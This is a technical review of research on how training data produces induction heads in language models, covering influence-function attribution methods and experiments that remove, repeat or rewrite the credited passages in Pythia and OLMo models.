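Which solution the model learns depends on how varied the run lengths are across the training set. If q(ℓ) is the probability of length ℓ, Kawata and colleagues define

R = largest value of q(ℓ)/ℓ, divided by the sum of q(ℓ)/ℓ over all lengths.

R is 1 if every sequence has the same length, and about 0.14 if the lengths are spread evenly from 10 to 19. Kawata and colleagues prove that a model trained on data with a low enough R copies correctly on sequences of any length, while one trained on data with a high R fails on some. This is because each length teaches a different positional rule, so varied lengths split the training signal among those rules, but every length strengthens the same matching rule. Having more possible triggers splits the signal for the matching rule, and the highest R at which the model still copies correctly at any length is inversely proportional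 to the number of triggers.

The proof covers a single attention layer trained with one large step for each weight matrix. Each input already includes the identity of the token before it, so no previous-token head has to form. But Kawata and colleagues found a similar switch between mechanisms with more standard training. If a model were retrained on a narrower range of lengths and then tested for accuracy on sequences like those in training, the behaviour would be intact even though the mechanism had changed.

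### Repeated passages and repeated documents

Although repetition may help build induction heads, duplicate documents in the training data weaken them. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) trained models on mostly unique text, with a small part repeated many times. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made a model with 800 million parameters perform like one half its size. Repetition harmed copying more than prediction in general. In one setting where 3% of the training data was repeated, the harm to copying was equivalent to a threefold cut in model size, compared with a 1.15-fold cut for ordinary test text. Prefix-matching scores also fell.

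Repeating training documents harms a model most at a moderate number of repeats. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) confirms this while holding constant the computation used for repeated data. In one case, repeated documents made up 10% of the training of a model with 344 million parameters. At the most harmful repeat count, the model did only as well as one trained with 67% of the computation and no repetition.

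The two findings are compatible because a model can attend to an earlier passage in its context, but an earlier training document can affect its predictions only through its weights. In the *Harry Potter* example, if the opening chapter appears once in the corpus, the first "Dursley" is still in context when the model predicts the second, and copying is the best way to complete the unfamiliar name. If the corpus contains a hundred copies of the chapter, the earlier copies are no longer in context when the model trains on a later one, so the later copies train it to memorise the chapter. Once it has, it can predict the second "Dursley" from memory, and the repetition within the chapter no longer trains it to copy.

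Musat and colleagues' result supports this explanation, since in their setting the induction head gets no gradient from data the model can predict from memory. Their proof covers memorised pairs of tokens, though, not documents. The 2022 study suggests that memorising also takes up capacity. That would explain the peak in the middle, because a large subset repeated a few times is too much to memorise, and a tiny subset repeated very often takes up little capacity.

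The reuse of single tokens across otherwise new sequences falls between these cases. In the recall task, Zucchet and colleagues asked about two tokens more often than the others, and the ability emerged up to twice as fast. The model still had to find each answer in the context, so the repetition helped it learn to look answers up there.

| What repeats | Where the model can find the answer | Effect on copying |
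|---|---|---|
| Token pairs within a context | In the context | Stronger or earlier induction heads |
| Single tokens across new contexts | In the context | Earlier emergence |
| Whole documents | In the weights, once memorised | Weaker copying and lower prefix-matching scores |

Both helpful kinds of repetition help only up to a point. When the queried token appears several times in a recall sequence, a model can often succeed by giving the most frequent answer, and Zucchet and colleagues found that heavy repetition led to solutions that didn't generalise well. Duplicating a credited XML file combines helpful and harmful repetition, since each copy shows the model more repeated pairs but also makes the file easier to memorise. A few copies might strengthen an induction head and a hundred might weaken it, so an experiment that tests only one number of copies can mislead.

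### Known causes as a check on attribution

In these experiments the researcher controls the cause of the behaviour, which is rarely possible with real corpora. Suppose a researcher mixes two kinds of generated text, one with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, the other with the values reversed. Repeated pairs are equally common in both, but in Aoyama and colleagues' grid only the first kind produced induction heads. A sound attribution method should therefore give the first kind higher scores, while a method that only detects repetition would score both kinds the same. The researcher could then test the scores by removing each kind in turn and retraining.

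The mixture would need its own trial runs, because a property's effect can change when data with that property is mixed with other data. Reddy's network always ended up relying on memory if even a small share of the sequences wasn't bursty, whereas Chan and colleagues' larger model learned from mixed data to use the context.

Some of these causes are also properties of the whole training set rather than of any single example. Every sequence in Kawata and colleagues' training set has the same structure, and the spread of lengths across the set leads to an induction head. Leave-one-out scores would miss that cause, just as they miss the joint effect of redundant files. The same problem arises with the number of rare classes in the image experiments.

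Real passages make it hard to isolate the effect of one property, because even a single XML file combines reliable repeats with many other properties. Reliable repetition can produce an induction head, but that doesn't show which property produced the head in a particular model. To find out, researchers have to score real passages for their effect on that head, or leave the text unchanged and mask the repeated tokens from the training loss.

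## Scoring training examples by their effect on one component

A researcher could test whether a real passage helped to build an induction head by removing the passage and retraining the model, but doing this for a million passages would be impractical. Chen and colleagues instead estimate every passage's effect from one training run. Their method, Mechanistic Data Attribution, adapts influence functions, a technique from statistics.

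### How an influence function works

Suppose training has found the parameters θ with the lowest average loss. A researcher then gives one training example, z, a small extra weight ε in the objective. The best parameters move slightly, and the influence function estimates how far.

The estimate needs the gradient of the loss on z, written ∇L(z), which lists how fast that loss rises as each weight increases. It also needs the Hessian, H, a matrix that describes the curvature of the average loss, meaning how fast its slope changes as the weights move. Where the curvature is high, a small change in the weights makes the model noticeably worse on the rest of the data.

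At the lowest point the average loss has no slope. The extra example adds a slope of ε∇L(z), and moving the weights by Δθ adds about HΔθ. The weights settle where the two cancel:

HΔθ + ε∇L(z) = 0, so Δθ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z).

Researchers usually want the effect on some measurement f, such as the loss on a test example. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of f and dividing by ε gives

influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z).

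A positive value means that giving z more weight would raise f. Removing z from a set of N training examples is equivalent to setting ε = −1/N, so the formula also predicts the effect of removal, provided the effect is small enough for a linear approximation.

Large neural networks don't meet the conditions of this derivation. Developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, and many settings of the weights fit the data equally well. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions. Barez and colleagues report that the original formula performs poorly in practice.

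Researchers therefore replace H with G + λI. The Gauss-Newton matrix G is the curvature the loss would have if the network's outputs changed linearly with its weights. The damping constant λ adds a little curvature in every direction, which guarantees an inverse. According to *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), the damped formula at unconverged weights approximates the "proximal Bregman response" instead of leave-one-out retraining. That response is how the model would change if it were trained to fit z better, with penalties for changing its predictions on other data and for moving far from its current weights.

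The estimate is therefore reliable only for models close to the current one. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) expected it to miss large nonlinear changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. Chen and colleagues nevertheless use it to trace how circuits form. A ranking of passages can still be useful when the predicted effect sizes are wrong, but showing that requires retraining.

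### Replacing the test loss with a probe

Grosse and colleagues could already divide an influence score among a model's layers, because their approximation treats different weight matrices as independent. Anthropic suggested using this to connect influence functions to circuits. But every part of the score still measured an effect on the model's output. The calculation also covered only the MLP weights and held the attention weights fixed, so it couldn't show how a training passage changes an induction head.

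Chen and colleagues make two changes. They replace the test loss with a probe of how well one component works. They also restrict the gradients and the curvature to that component's own weights, c:

score of z = −∇L(z) · H⁻¹∇f, with every term computed on c alone.

L(z) is still the ordinary loss for predicting the passage, since that is how the model learns from it. The procedure has six steps:

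1. Track a score such as prefix matching across checkpoints, and choose a head and the stretch of training in which it forms.
2. Estimate the curvature for that head's weights from a sample of the training data.
3. Run the probe on artificial sequences and compute its gradient.
4. Multiply this gradient by the inverse curvature.
5. For each training passage, compute the gradient of its loss, multiply it by the result of step 4 and reverse the sign.
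6. Sort the passages by score.

The order saves a great deal of work, because the expensive multiplication in step 4 happens once per probe instead of once per passage.

A component with only two weights can illustrate what the curvature contributes. Suppose the weights don't interact, the curvature is 4 for the first and 1 for the second, and the probe's gradient is (2, 1).

| Passage | Loss gradient | Score without curvature | Score with curvature |
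|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−2, 0) | −(2 × −2) = 4 | −(2 × ¼ × −2) = 1 |
| B | (0, −2) | −(1 × −2) = 2 | −(1 × 1 × −2) = 2 |

Training on A raises the first weight, and training on B raises the second. The probe is twice as sensitive to the first weight, so A scores higher than B if the curvature is left out. But the loss on the rest of the training data curves four times as sharply along the first weight as along the second. Including the curvature reverses the ranking, so a poor estimate of it can lead to the wrong passages being credited.

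### Probes for the two kinds of head

For a previous-token head, the probe is the average attention from each position to the one before it, measured on random sequences. A head's attention depends only on the matrices that produce its queries and keys, so Chen and colleagues compute the score on these two matrices.

The induction probe also measures copying. Its sequences consist of a random block of tokens, repeated. At each position t, Chen and colleagues find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and take the token after it, y(t), as the one to copy. They then add up how much the head's own output raises the logit of that token:

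f = sum over t of r(t) · u(y(t)), averaged over the sequences.

Here r(t) is the vector that the head adds to the residual stream, and u(y) is the unembedding direction for token y. The probe measures only the head's direct contribution to the logits, not its effects through later layers. It depends on all four of the head's matrices (query, key, value and output). The value matrix selects the information to copy, and the output matrix writes that information to the residual stream.

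The query and key matrices need to be treated together because attention depends on the product of a query and a key, so the effect of changing one matrix depends on the other. Separate curvature estimates would set this interaction to zero. Chen and colleagues stack the two matrices into a single block so that the estimate includes the correlation between their gradients. They don't multiply the matrices together, because their approximation applies to linear maps and the trained parameters are the two matrices, not their product. They score the value and output matrices separately and add those scores to the query-key score, arguing that the remaining interactions are negligible.

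Their mathematics also suggests why repetitive text ranks so high. For a simplified head, they derive the change to the query matrix that would increase attention to the correct position. It is proportional to the difference between the representation at that position and the average representation that the head currently attends to. A passage scores well if training on it would change the matrix in a similar way, as is often true of repetitive passages. The difference shrinks to zero as the head learns to attend only to the correct position, so the same passage can have a large effect on a partly formed head but very little once the head is fully formed.

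*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) fits a readable set of rules to the model's behaviour, then scores fine-tuning examples by how they shift those rules. Researchers don't have to choose a head, so they can't probe the wrong one, but the scores aren't directly linked to a component.

### What the curvature estimate assumes

Even one head can have too many weights for an exact calculation. In OLMo-2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, the query and key matrices of one head hold about a million weights, so their full curvature matrix would have about 1.1 trillion entries. Chen and colleagues use an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which replaces that matrix with two smaller ones that, for this head, have about 17 million entries in total.

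EK-FAC saves this space by making several assumptions:

- The network's outputs respond linearly to small changes in its weights. This is the Gauss-Newton step.
- Different blocks of weights don't interact.
- Within a block, the inputs to a weight matrix are statistically independent of the gradients at its output. This assumption fails if, for instance, unusual inputs also produce the largest errors.

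The eigenvalue correction reduces the error from the independence assumption. EK-FAC measures the actual curvature along directions in weight space given by the two small matrices, but it can't correct the directions themselves.

Language models add a difficulty because every token in a passage uses the same weights. Grosse and colleagues treat the tokens as independent when they estimate the directions, and account for the dependence only when they measure the curvature along each direction. The independence assumption is especially doubtful for text that repeats the same few tokens.

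In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested how much these assumptions reduce the scores' accuracy. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, then retrained them about 5,000 times per setting on random halves of the data to check how well the scores predicted the results. Better curvature estimates generally gave better predictions.

The most harmful assumption depended on the stage of training. After 10 passes through the data, the Gauss-Newton step accounted for about 72% of the predictive accuracy lost between the exact Hessian and the crudest approximation, compared with only 5% after 1,000 passes. Induction heads form early in training, when this step may be least reliable. But the networks tested had no attention heads, so the percentages may not carry over to transformers.

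Researchers could test the approximation directly in a small model. In Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters, the same block has only 8,192 weights, so its full curvature matrix has about 67 million entries. Researchers could compute and invert a matrix of that size without the independence assumption, then check whether the ranking of passages changes.

### The formation window

Scoring every passage in a whole training run would take too much computation, so Chen and colleagues concentrate on the steps in which the head forms. These run from when the head's induction score rises above its early noise level of about 0.1 until it levels off at about 0.4 to 0.5. They measure the score on random sequences of 8 to 20 tokens that appear twice.

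For the main induction head in Pythia-14M, they scored all 1,024,000 passages from steps 1,000 to 1,999 instead of a sample, in case a few rare ones mattered a great deal. The scores were moderately concentrated, with the top 10% of passages supplying up to half of the total positive influence.

The head's induction score rose sharply within the window, but high-scoring passages were spread evenly across it, so the rise did not coincide with a burst of helpful text. A shuffled corpus would produce this even spread anyway, and the spread doesn't show that a passage has the same effect no matter when the model reads it.

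### Effects through earlier components

Chen and colleagues state an important limit: the score counts only a passage's direct effect on the chosen component. If c stands for an induction head's weights and u for those of the previous-token head it relies on, a passage changes the induction probe by roughly

(∂f/∂c) × change in c + (∂f/∂u) × change in u.

The score estimates the first term and omits the second. Suppose passage A would raise the probe by 1 through the induction head and by 3 through the previous-token head, while passage B would raise it by 2 through the induction head alone. Passage B ranks higher because it scores 2 and passage A scores 1, although B's total effect is half as large.

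The restricted curvature describes how the head's weights would change if the rest of the model stayed fixed, but in real training all the weights change together.

The choice of window can make the omission worse. In Pythia-14M, Chen and colleagues analysed the previous-token head over steps 0 to 1,199 and the induction head over steps 1,000 to 1,999. Their induction scores therefore leave out text that helped the induction head by building the previous-token head before step 1,000. In the three larger Pythia models, the two windows overlap almost completely.

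Chen and colleagues decided against adding up the influence along the whole path because the sum would be noisy and wouldn't show which head the training examples had affected. A compromise would be to keep the induction probe, compute a second score on the previous-token head's weights, and report the two scores separately.

### Checks on the scores

Chen and colleagues repeated the scoring with different random seeds, and the top-ranked passages were highly consistent. Random noise therefore doesn't explain the ranking, but a systematic error still could, since a biased curvature estimate would rank the same wrong passages highly every time.

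Chen and colleagues also compared heads in Pythia-14M. The three strongest induction heads shared many of their top passages with each other, but far fewer with three heads that don't perform induction. When they scored one induction head's top 100,000 passages for every head, the scores for induction heads were about ten times those for most other heads.

The method is therefore not just picking out passages that are hard to predict and affect the whole model. Because of the overlap, though, a score can identify text that favours induction in general but can't easily show why one head learned it rather than another.

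A simpler probe measured only whether the head attended to the right position. The passages it selected had a weaker effect on induction heads when Chen and colleagues added them to training. Attention within a head doesn't depend on its value and output matrices, so this probe doesn't measure how a passage changes what the head copies.

Scoring took 11.6 GPU-hours for Pythia-14M and 384 for OLMo-2-7B. The larger model has about 500 times as many parameters but needed only about 33 times as much GPU time, partly because the calculation covers one head rather than the whole network. The comparison is rough because the number of passages scored varied between models. Chen and colleagues lacked the resources to retrain the OLMo models, so they could only inspect the top passages for those models. These included lists of similar phrases, tables and fragments of code, often repeating a structure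 rather than exact tokens. The top passages look plausible, but inspecting them doesn't show that they helped to build the heads.

### Influence without a Hessian

The classical formula has no obvious meaning at a checkpoint in the middle of training, where the loss is still falling. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, offer an alternative that considers many nearby models instead of one. Each possible setting of the weights, w, gets a probability proportional to

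exp(−(sum of the losses ℓᵢ(w)) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where w* is the checkpoint and ℓᵢ(w) is the loss on training example i. This distribution is a local posterior. It favours models that fit the data well, and the constant γ controls how strongly it favours models close to the checkpoint.

Giving example i more weight makes models with a high loss on it less probable. If those models also tend to have a low value of some measurement φ, the average of φ rises. Working this out exactly gives

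influence of example i on φ = −Cov(ℓᵢ, φ),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together across the nearby models. No Hessian appears in the formula.

This method gives the same answers for the two-weight example. If we ignore the pull towards the checkpoint, curvatures of 4 and 1 make the local posterior a bell curve with a variance of ¼ along the first weight and 1 along the second. Close to the checkpoint, the probe changes as 2w₁ + w₂ and the loss on passage A as −2w₁. Their covariance is −4 × ¼ = −1, so A scores 1. The loss on passage B changes as −2w₂, so its covariance with the probe is −2 and B scores 2.

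Kreer and colleagues prove that the damped classical formula is the first term in an expansion of the covariance. The remaining terms reflect how the loss behaves further from the checkpoint.

The method estimates the covariance by taking small training steps from the checkpoint, with added random noise and a pull back towards the start. It records the losses at each step, then calculates how they vary together. It needs no setup and scores every pair of tokens at once. In a speed comparison, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models tested, but about five times slower on small image models.

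The method's accuracy is less settled. When Kreer and colleagues retrained image classifiers on random subsets of their data, the covariance predicted the results about as well as EK-FAC. It did worse when they fine-tuned Pythia-14M, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling nearby language models. There is also no good rule yet for choosing γ, although γ partly defines what the method measures.

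### When influence changes during training

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, use this covariance to argue that influence isn't a fixed property of an example. Their theory imagines a model moving from one kind of solution to another. Partway through, the local posterior gives probability π to the new solution and 1 − π to the old one. The covariance between the losses on examples i and j is then

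average covariance within each solution + π(1 − π) × dᵢ × dⱼ,

where dᵢ and dⱼ are the differences in average loss between the two solutions.

The added term is largest when the two solutions are equally likely, because π(1 − π) is then 0.25, compared with about 0.05 when π is 0.95. Influence can therefore peak during a transition, and the peak is highest for the examples on which the solutions differ most. Influence can also change sign, because two examples that help each other under the old solution may interfere under the new one.

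Lee and colleagues tested these predictions on a small artificial task. A two-layer linear network learned the features of eight plants and animals, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. Such a network learns broad distinctions before narrower ones, separating animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats.

The dog's influence on the sparrow changed sign during training. Training on the dog helped with the sparrow while the network was learning to separate animals from plants, since dogs and sparrows are both animals, but hurt once the network began to separate mammals from birds. Influence peaked when the network's internal representations of the two groups split apart.

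A formula for this simple network gave the same pattern. So did leave-one-out retraining, in which Lee and colleagues removed the dog and tracked the effect on the other items' losses throughout training. The close match between the covariance and the retraining is weaker evidence than it seems, because Lee and colleagues displayed the sampling settings that agreed best with the retraining. The formula and the retraining don't depend on those settings, and they are enough to show that influence changes sign.

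Lee and colleagues then removed the dog for only 100 passes through the data at a time, starting at different points in a run of 10,000. Removing it hurt the network's learning of the cat most around pass 3,000, and helped it most around pass 6,000, because by then the network had to tell the two apart. For the sparrow, the critical period came earlier. Both results matched the timing the influence scores predicted. A single leave-one-out score from the end of training can't separate these opposite effects.

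The language-model evidence fits the theory but is weaker. In public Pythia checkpoints, learning either opening or closing brackets helped the model learn the other very early in training, but the two soon began to interfere. Lee and colleagues also trained their own version of Pythia-14M and saved it every 100 steps. They measured influence between artificial sequences that shared no tokens with one another, each with a second half that repeated its first. As induction heads formed, influence between the second halves of different sequences rose sharply, while influence between the first halves stayed low. The heads' induction scores began to rise just before the influence did. This timing is only correlational evidence, and the covariance estimates come from the kind of model in which Kreer and colleagues found sampling difficult.

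Lee and colleagues provide more direct evidence from an intervention in a model with three million parameters. They quadrupled the training weight of tokens that continue a repeated pair, for 500 steps at a time. Doing this in the first 1,500 steps delayed or disrupted the induction head, whereas doing it after step 4,000 made the head form sooner.

This means that a low score from Chen and colleagues' method inside the formation window doesn't show that a passage was unimportant earlier. Some attribution methods cover more of the training run by adding up scores from many checkpoints. But as Lee and colleagues point out, a passage that helps at one stage and harms at another could get a total near zero. Reporting the scores separately for each checkpoint avoids this cancellation and also indicates when in training removing a passage is likely to have the largest effect.

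## Removing, repeating and rewriting the credited examples

An influence score predicts how a component would change if the model trained more, or less, on one passage. Chen and colleagues tested such predictions by retraining the four smallest Pythia models (14 million to 160 million parameters) with the top-ranked passages removed or repeated. They studied one induction head and one previous-token head in each model.

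### The retraining runs

They kept Pythia's original settings, data order and random seeds, so that each retrained model would differ from the original only because of the passages they changed. They also saved checkpoints much more often, because the public ones can be 1,000 steps apart and most of an induction head's formation can happen between two of them.

The removal runs masked the gradients of the credited passages, so the passages stayed in the training sequence but had no effect on the weights. The repetition runs inserted copies of the credited passages at a chosen step. Each training step uses 1,024 passages, so 100,000 copies add almost 100 consecutive updates made up only of copies. Control runs changed the same number of randomly chosen passages.

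The table gives the figures for the induction heads.

| Model | Steps in the window | Passages scored | Passages masked | Copies inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 at step 900 |
| 31M | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 120,000 at step 800 |
| 70M | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 at step 700 |
| 160M | 0–799 | 819,200 | 80,000 | 100,000 at step 600 |

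The masked passages make up 9.8% of the window in every model. For the previous-token heads, the share is between 8% and 10% in the three smaller models and 1.4% in the largest.

Masking the credited passages delayed or suppressed both kinds of head, while masking random passages changed little. Inserting copies of the credited passages made the heads form sooner than inserting random passages did. Passages scored for one induction head in the 14M model also affected its other induction heads.

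The repetition runs changed when the text appeared as well as how often. In the 14M model, the credited passages come from steps 1,000 to 1,999, but the copies were inserted at step 900, so the model trained on each passage early and then again at its usual step. The random control had the same schedule, so timing alone can't explain why the credited text worked better. But the runs can't separate the effect of repeating the text from the effect of showing it earlier.

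In the 70M and 160M models, the induction score dropped early in the repetition runs. Chen and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the head was forming faster. It could also be a sign of disrupted training, since a hundred updates on markup and junk strings are an abrupt change in data for a small model. Their comparison in the 14M model gives some support to this second reading. Spreading natural passages over steps 900 to 1,400 worked better than inserting them all at once, and they suggest that a concentrated burst disrupts training.

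### Whether the examples were necessary

Most of the removal and repetition runs ended at similar scores, so the credited passages were necessary only for the heads to form as early as they did. Chen and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the removal runs, that the passages are necessary for the heads to develop. In their summary for general readers, they claim only that they controlled the "emergence rate" of the circuits.

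The removal still left at least half of the positive influence in the training data. Positive influence also outweighed negative influence throughout the window. Induction helps predict so many kinds of text that most large samples of ordinary text would probably push a head toward induction.

A more drastic run supports this explanation. When Chen and colleagues masked a random 95% of the passages in the window, leaving about 50 per step, the induction score still rose appreciably.

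A head can still form when a random 95% of its training text is removed, yet removing a chosen 10% holds it back, because only the chosen removal lowers the average update much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a batch has 1,000 passages. Each of the 100 credited passages pushes the head towards induction by 9 units, and each of the other 900 by 1 unit, so the two groups contribute equally.

| Passages used | Average push per passage |
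|---|---|
| All 1,000 | (900 + 900) / 1,000 = 1.8 |
| The 900 that are not credited | 900 / 900 = 1.0 |
| A random 50, of which 5 are credited | (45 + 45) / 50 = 1.8 |

Removing the credited passages almost halves the average push, while removing passages at random leaves the average the same but makes the push vary more between batches. Masking most of a batch also doesn't necessarily make the updates much smaller, because Adam, the algorithm that trained Pythia, rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients.

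The 95% run has two limits as a test of necessity. It began after 1,000 steps of ordinary training, when much of the previous-token head had already formed, so it shows how little text is enough to finish forming an induction head but gives little evidence of how much is needed to start one. The masking was also random, so repetitive passages kept their usual share of the remaining text.

Neither run tests whether an induction head would form without any repetitive text. Aoyama and colleagues came closer to testing this, since no heads formed in their models when too few passages contained a repeated pair. So repetition in general may well be necessary, even though the 100,000 passages that Chen and colleagues masked were not.

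### What the credited passages have in common

The top-ranked passages differ widely in subject. One is an XML file for a colour scheme, where each colour's name is followed by a long coded string that hardly changes from one entry to the next. A list of degree courses at a Romanian university repeats the same web link, hundreds of characters long, in record after record. A mathematics question repeats the LaTeX code for a category of topological spaces.

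In the clearest cases, a long string that the model could hardly have predicted appears twice. After the first few characters of the second copy, the model can predict the rest from the first copy. These repeats are reliable in Aoyama and colleagues' sense, because the same token follows each time. The model is also unlikely to have memorised such strings, so it has to use the context.

Short-range repetition doesn't fully explain the effect, because the credited text still did better than comparison text that Chen and colleagues had matched to it on repeated pairs and triples of tokens. The difference might come from the length of the repeated stretch or the distance between its two copies, neither of which is captured by counting pairs and triples. Researchers could test this by matching the comparison text on those properties too.

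Within this kind of text, passages from different points in training seem interchangeable. Chen and colleagues replaced the credited passages in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with credited passages from steps 1,000 to 1,100, 1,300 to 1,400 or 1,900 to 2,000. All three replacements worked better than random text, by more than three standard errors.

This swap changed where the text came from, but the model trained on all of it at the same stage. The result therefore doesn't conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that extra weight on repeated tokens can hinder an induction head early in training and help it later.

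Chen and colleagues infer that a head forms by steady accumulation, with the model taking in useful signal at a constant rate until it passes a threshold. Credited passages would then make the head form sooner because they carry more of that signal. The swap and the even spread of high scores across the window both fit this account. The 95% run fits it less well, because if the threshold were a total amount of useful text, cutting the supply to a twentieth should have nearly stopped the head's progress. The quality of the average update seems to matter at least as much as the amount of text behind it.

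### Synthetic text with the same structure

If the structure of the credited passages is what helps, text with the same structure and different content should help too. Chen and colleagues tested this by generating such text automatically:

1. They took the 2,000 passages with the highest scores for the induction head in the 14M model.
2. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, to describe the fixed template behind the passages and ignore their subject. This produced about 900 distinct templates.
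3. They asked the same model to write a short Python program for each template, which fills it with new content.
4. They inserted the programs' output into the training of all four models.

The scores below are from the end of each training interval.

| Model | Synthetic passages | Score without them | Score with them | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 | 0.053 |
| 31M | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 | 0.051 |
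| 70M | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 | 0.048 |
| 160M | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 | 0.050 |

The gains are almost equal, although the smallest model received ten times as many synthetic passages as the largest. The interval ends around the time the head levels off, so a higher score may mean that the head formed earlier, and the difference might have faded with more training.

These runs are good evidence that the original content of the passages isn't essential, but weaker evidence that the influence scores found the right structures. Programs that fill in templates tend to produce repetitive text whatever passages the templates came from, so a better control would put 2,000 random passages through the same procedure.

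One comparison comes close to such a control. When Chen and colleagues built the templates from passages they had scored for the 160M model, the synthetic text raised that model's induction score only from 0.508 to 0.521, so not all text from the procedure is equally useful. Strangely, though, passages credited for the 160M model gave about a quarter of the gain that passages credited for the 14M model did.

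They take the success of the 14M templates as evidence that the same structures drive induction heads at every scale. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the larger model's own templates did worse. Its influence scores may be less accurate, or the one head they scored may not represent induction in that model well. The table also gives only one figure per model, with no spread across seeds, so some of the gap could be noise.

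In a separate set of 25 runs on the 14M model, Chen and colleagues inserted between 12,500 and 100,000 passages of synthetic, credited or random text. Synthetic text worked better than the credited originals up to 50,000 passages, but the originals worked better at 100,000, so a test of only one amount could have favoured either source. The researchers suggest that the synthetic text ran out of variety. With about 900 templates, 100,000 passages would mean an average of more than 100 from each.

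### When induction moves to other heads

A test that follows one head assumes that the head keeps the same function. This was reasonable in the 14M model, where every induction head remained an induction head and no other head became one.

The assumption failed in the 160M model, where the head that lost 0.26 stopped behaving like an induction head altogether. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models can redistribute a circuit's work among many heads.

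Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has four induction heads and that a change to the data affects them as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Head 2 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Head 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Head 4 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Strongest head | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Total | 1.20 | 1.24 |

A researcher who followed only head 1 would report that the circuit had lost half its strength, although the strongest head has weakened by a tenth and the total has hardly changed. If the behaviour also stayed the same, the measurement of head 1 would suggest that the behaviour didn't depend on induction, even though it may have.

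The main results of Chen and colleagues each follow one head, so part of an apparent delay in the 160M model could come from induction moving to other heads. Tracking every head's score would reveal this. But adding up attention scores doesn't measure how much the model uses induction, so it would also help to ablate all the strong induction heads together in each retrained model.

The random-removal run also matters here because a small disturbance early in training might change which head learns induction. If removing random passages also kept the same head from learning induction, the credited text wouldn't be the cause.

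### The change in in-context learning

Chen and colleagues also measured a behaviour in the same runs. A model that makes good use of context should predict late tokens in a text better than early ones. Olsson and colleagues measured this by subtracting the loss at the 50th token from the loss at the 500th. Chen and colleagues replaced the 50th token with an average:

in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − average loss over the first 50 tokens.

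Late tokens are usually easier to predict, so this difference is normally negative, and a more negative value means more in-context learning. Chen and colleagues describe a positive score as good, which implies that they use the opposite sign.

The two versions can give very different values. Suppose the loss averages 5.0 over the first 50 tokens, is 4.0 at the 50th and is 3.6 at the 500th. The original version gives a drop of 0.4 and the newer one a drop of 1.4. Most of the 1.4 comes from improvement within the first 50 tokens, where a model gains a lot just from seeing the start of a sentence. Both versions are rough measures, because a model can use context in many ways besides copying.

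The behavioural measurement used WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, so it is more realistic than the induction score, which uses random tokens.

In-context learning was worse when removing credited passages held back the induction heads, and better when extra copies made the heads form earlier. Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning.

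The improvement in both measurements is more informative than the decline, because many kinds of damage to a model would lower both, but general damage can't raise them. The behaviour and the heads also both appeared early, which supports a link, since a behaviour with an independent source would not be expected to shift with the heads.

But the runs changed only the data, so they can't show whether the improvement came through the induction heads. Passages full of long repeats might also strengthen previous-token heads or other copying heads that the induction score misses.

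### Rewriting the examples

Removing or repeating an example changes how much a model trains on it. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) also changed what the model learns from it. The team, which includes all three inventors of Mechanistic Data Attribution, studied supervised fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from example conversations how to respond to instructions.

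Luo and colleagues mainly tested abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. One training example pairs a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a reply that a fictional character doesn't have one. They scored 64,000 training examples by how much each would raise the probability of abstaining replies to 300 other questions. They then selected the 1,600 highest-scoring examples, which should encourage abstention, and the 1,600 lowest-scoring, which should discourage it.

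They retrained four open models, with between one and seven billion parameters, after making one of these changes to a selected group:

- deleting the examples
- doubling their weight in the training loss
- replacing each response with one that declines to answer
- replacing each response with one that agrees to comply

Every run started from the same base model and kept the data in the same order. As a control, Luo and colleagues made the same changes to random examples.

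Deleting or doubling the credited examples had weak and inconsistent effects, and did not reliably work better than doing the same to random examples. Some changes moved abstention in the opposite direction from the prediction. Using other weights, or selecting 800 or 3,200 examples instead of 1,600, produced no consistent pattern either.

Rewriting the same examples worked much better. The models abstained more when the examples were given abstaining responses and less when they were given compliant ones, and the effect generally grew with the number of examples. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after the researchers inserted abstaining responses.

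| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

The models also declined more questions they should have answered. In OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were correct fell from 77% to about 71% or 68%, depending on the group. Rewriting random examples lowered it to 73%.

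The lowest-scoring examples often had the largest effect, which makes sense because many of them pair a doubtful question with a confident answer. Replacing that answer with an abstention reverses what the example teaches. When Luo and colleagues recomputed the influence scores with the new responses, these examples changed from discouraging abstention to encouraging it.

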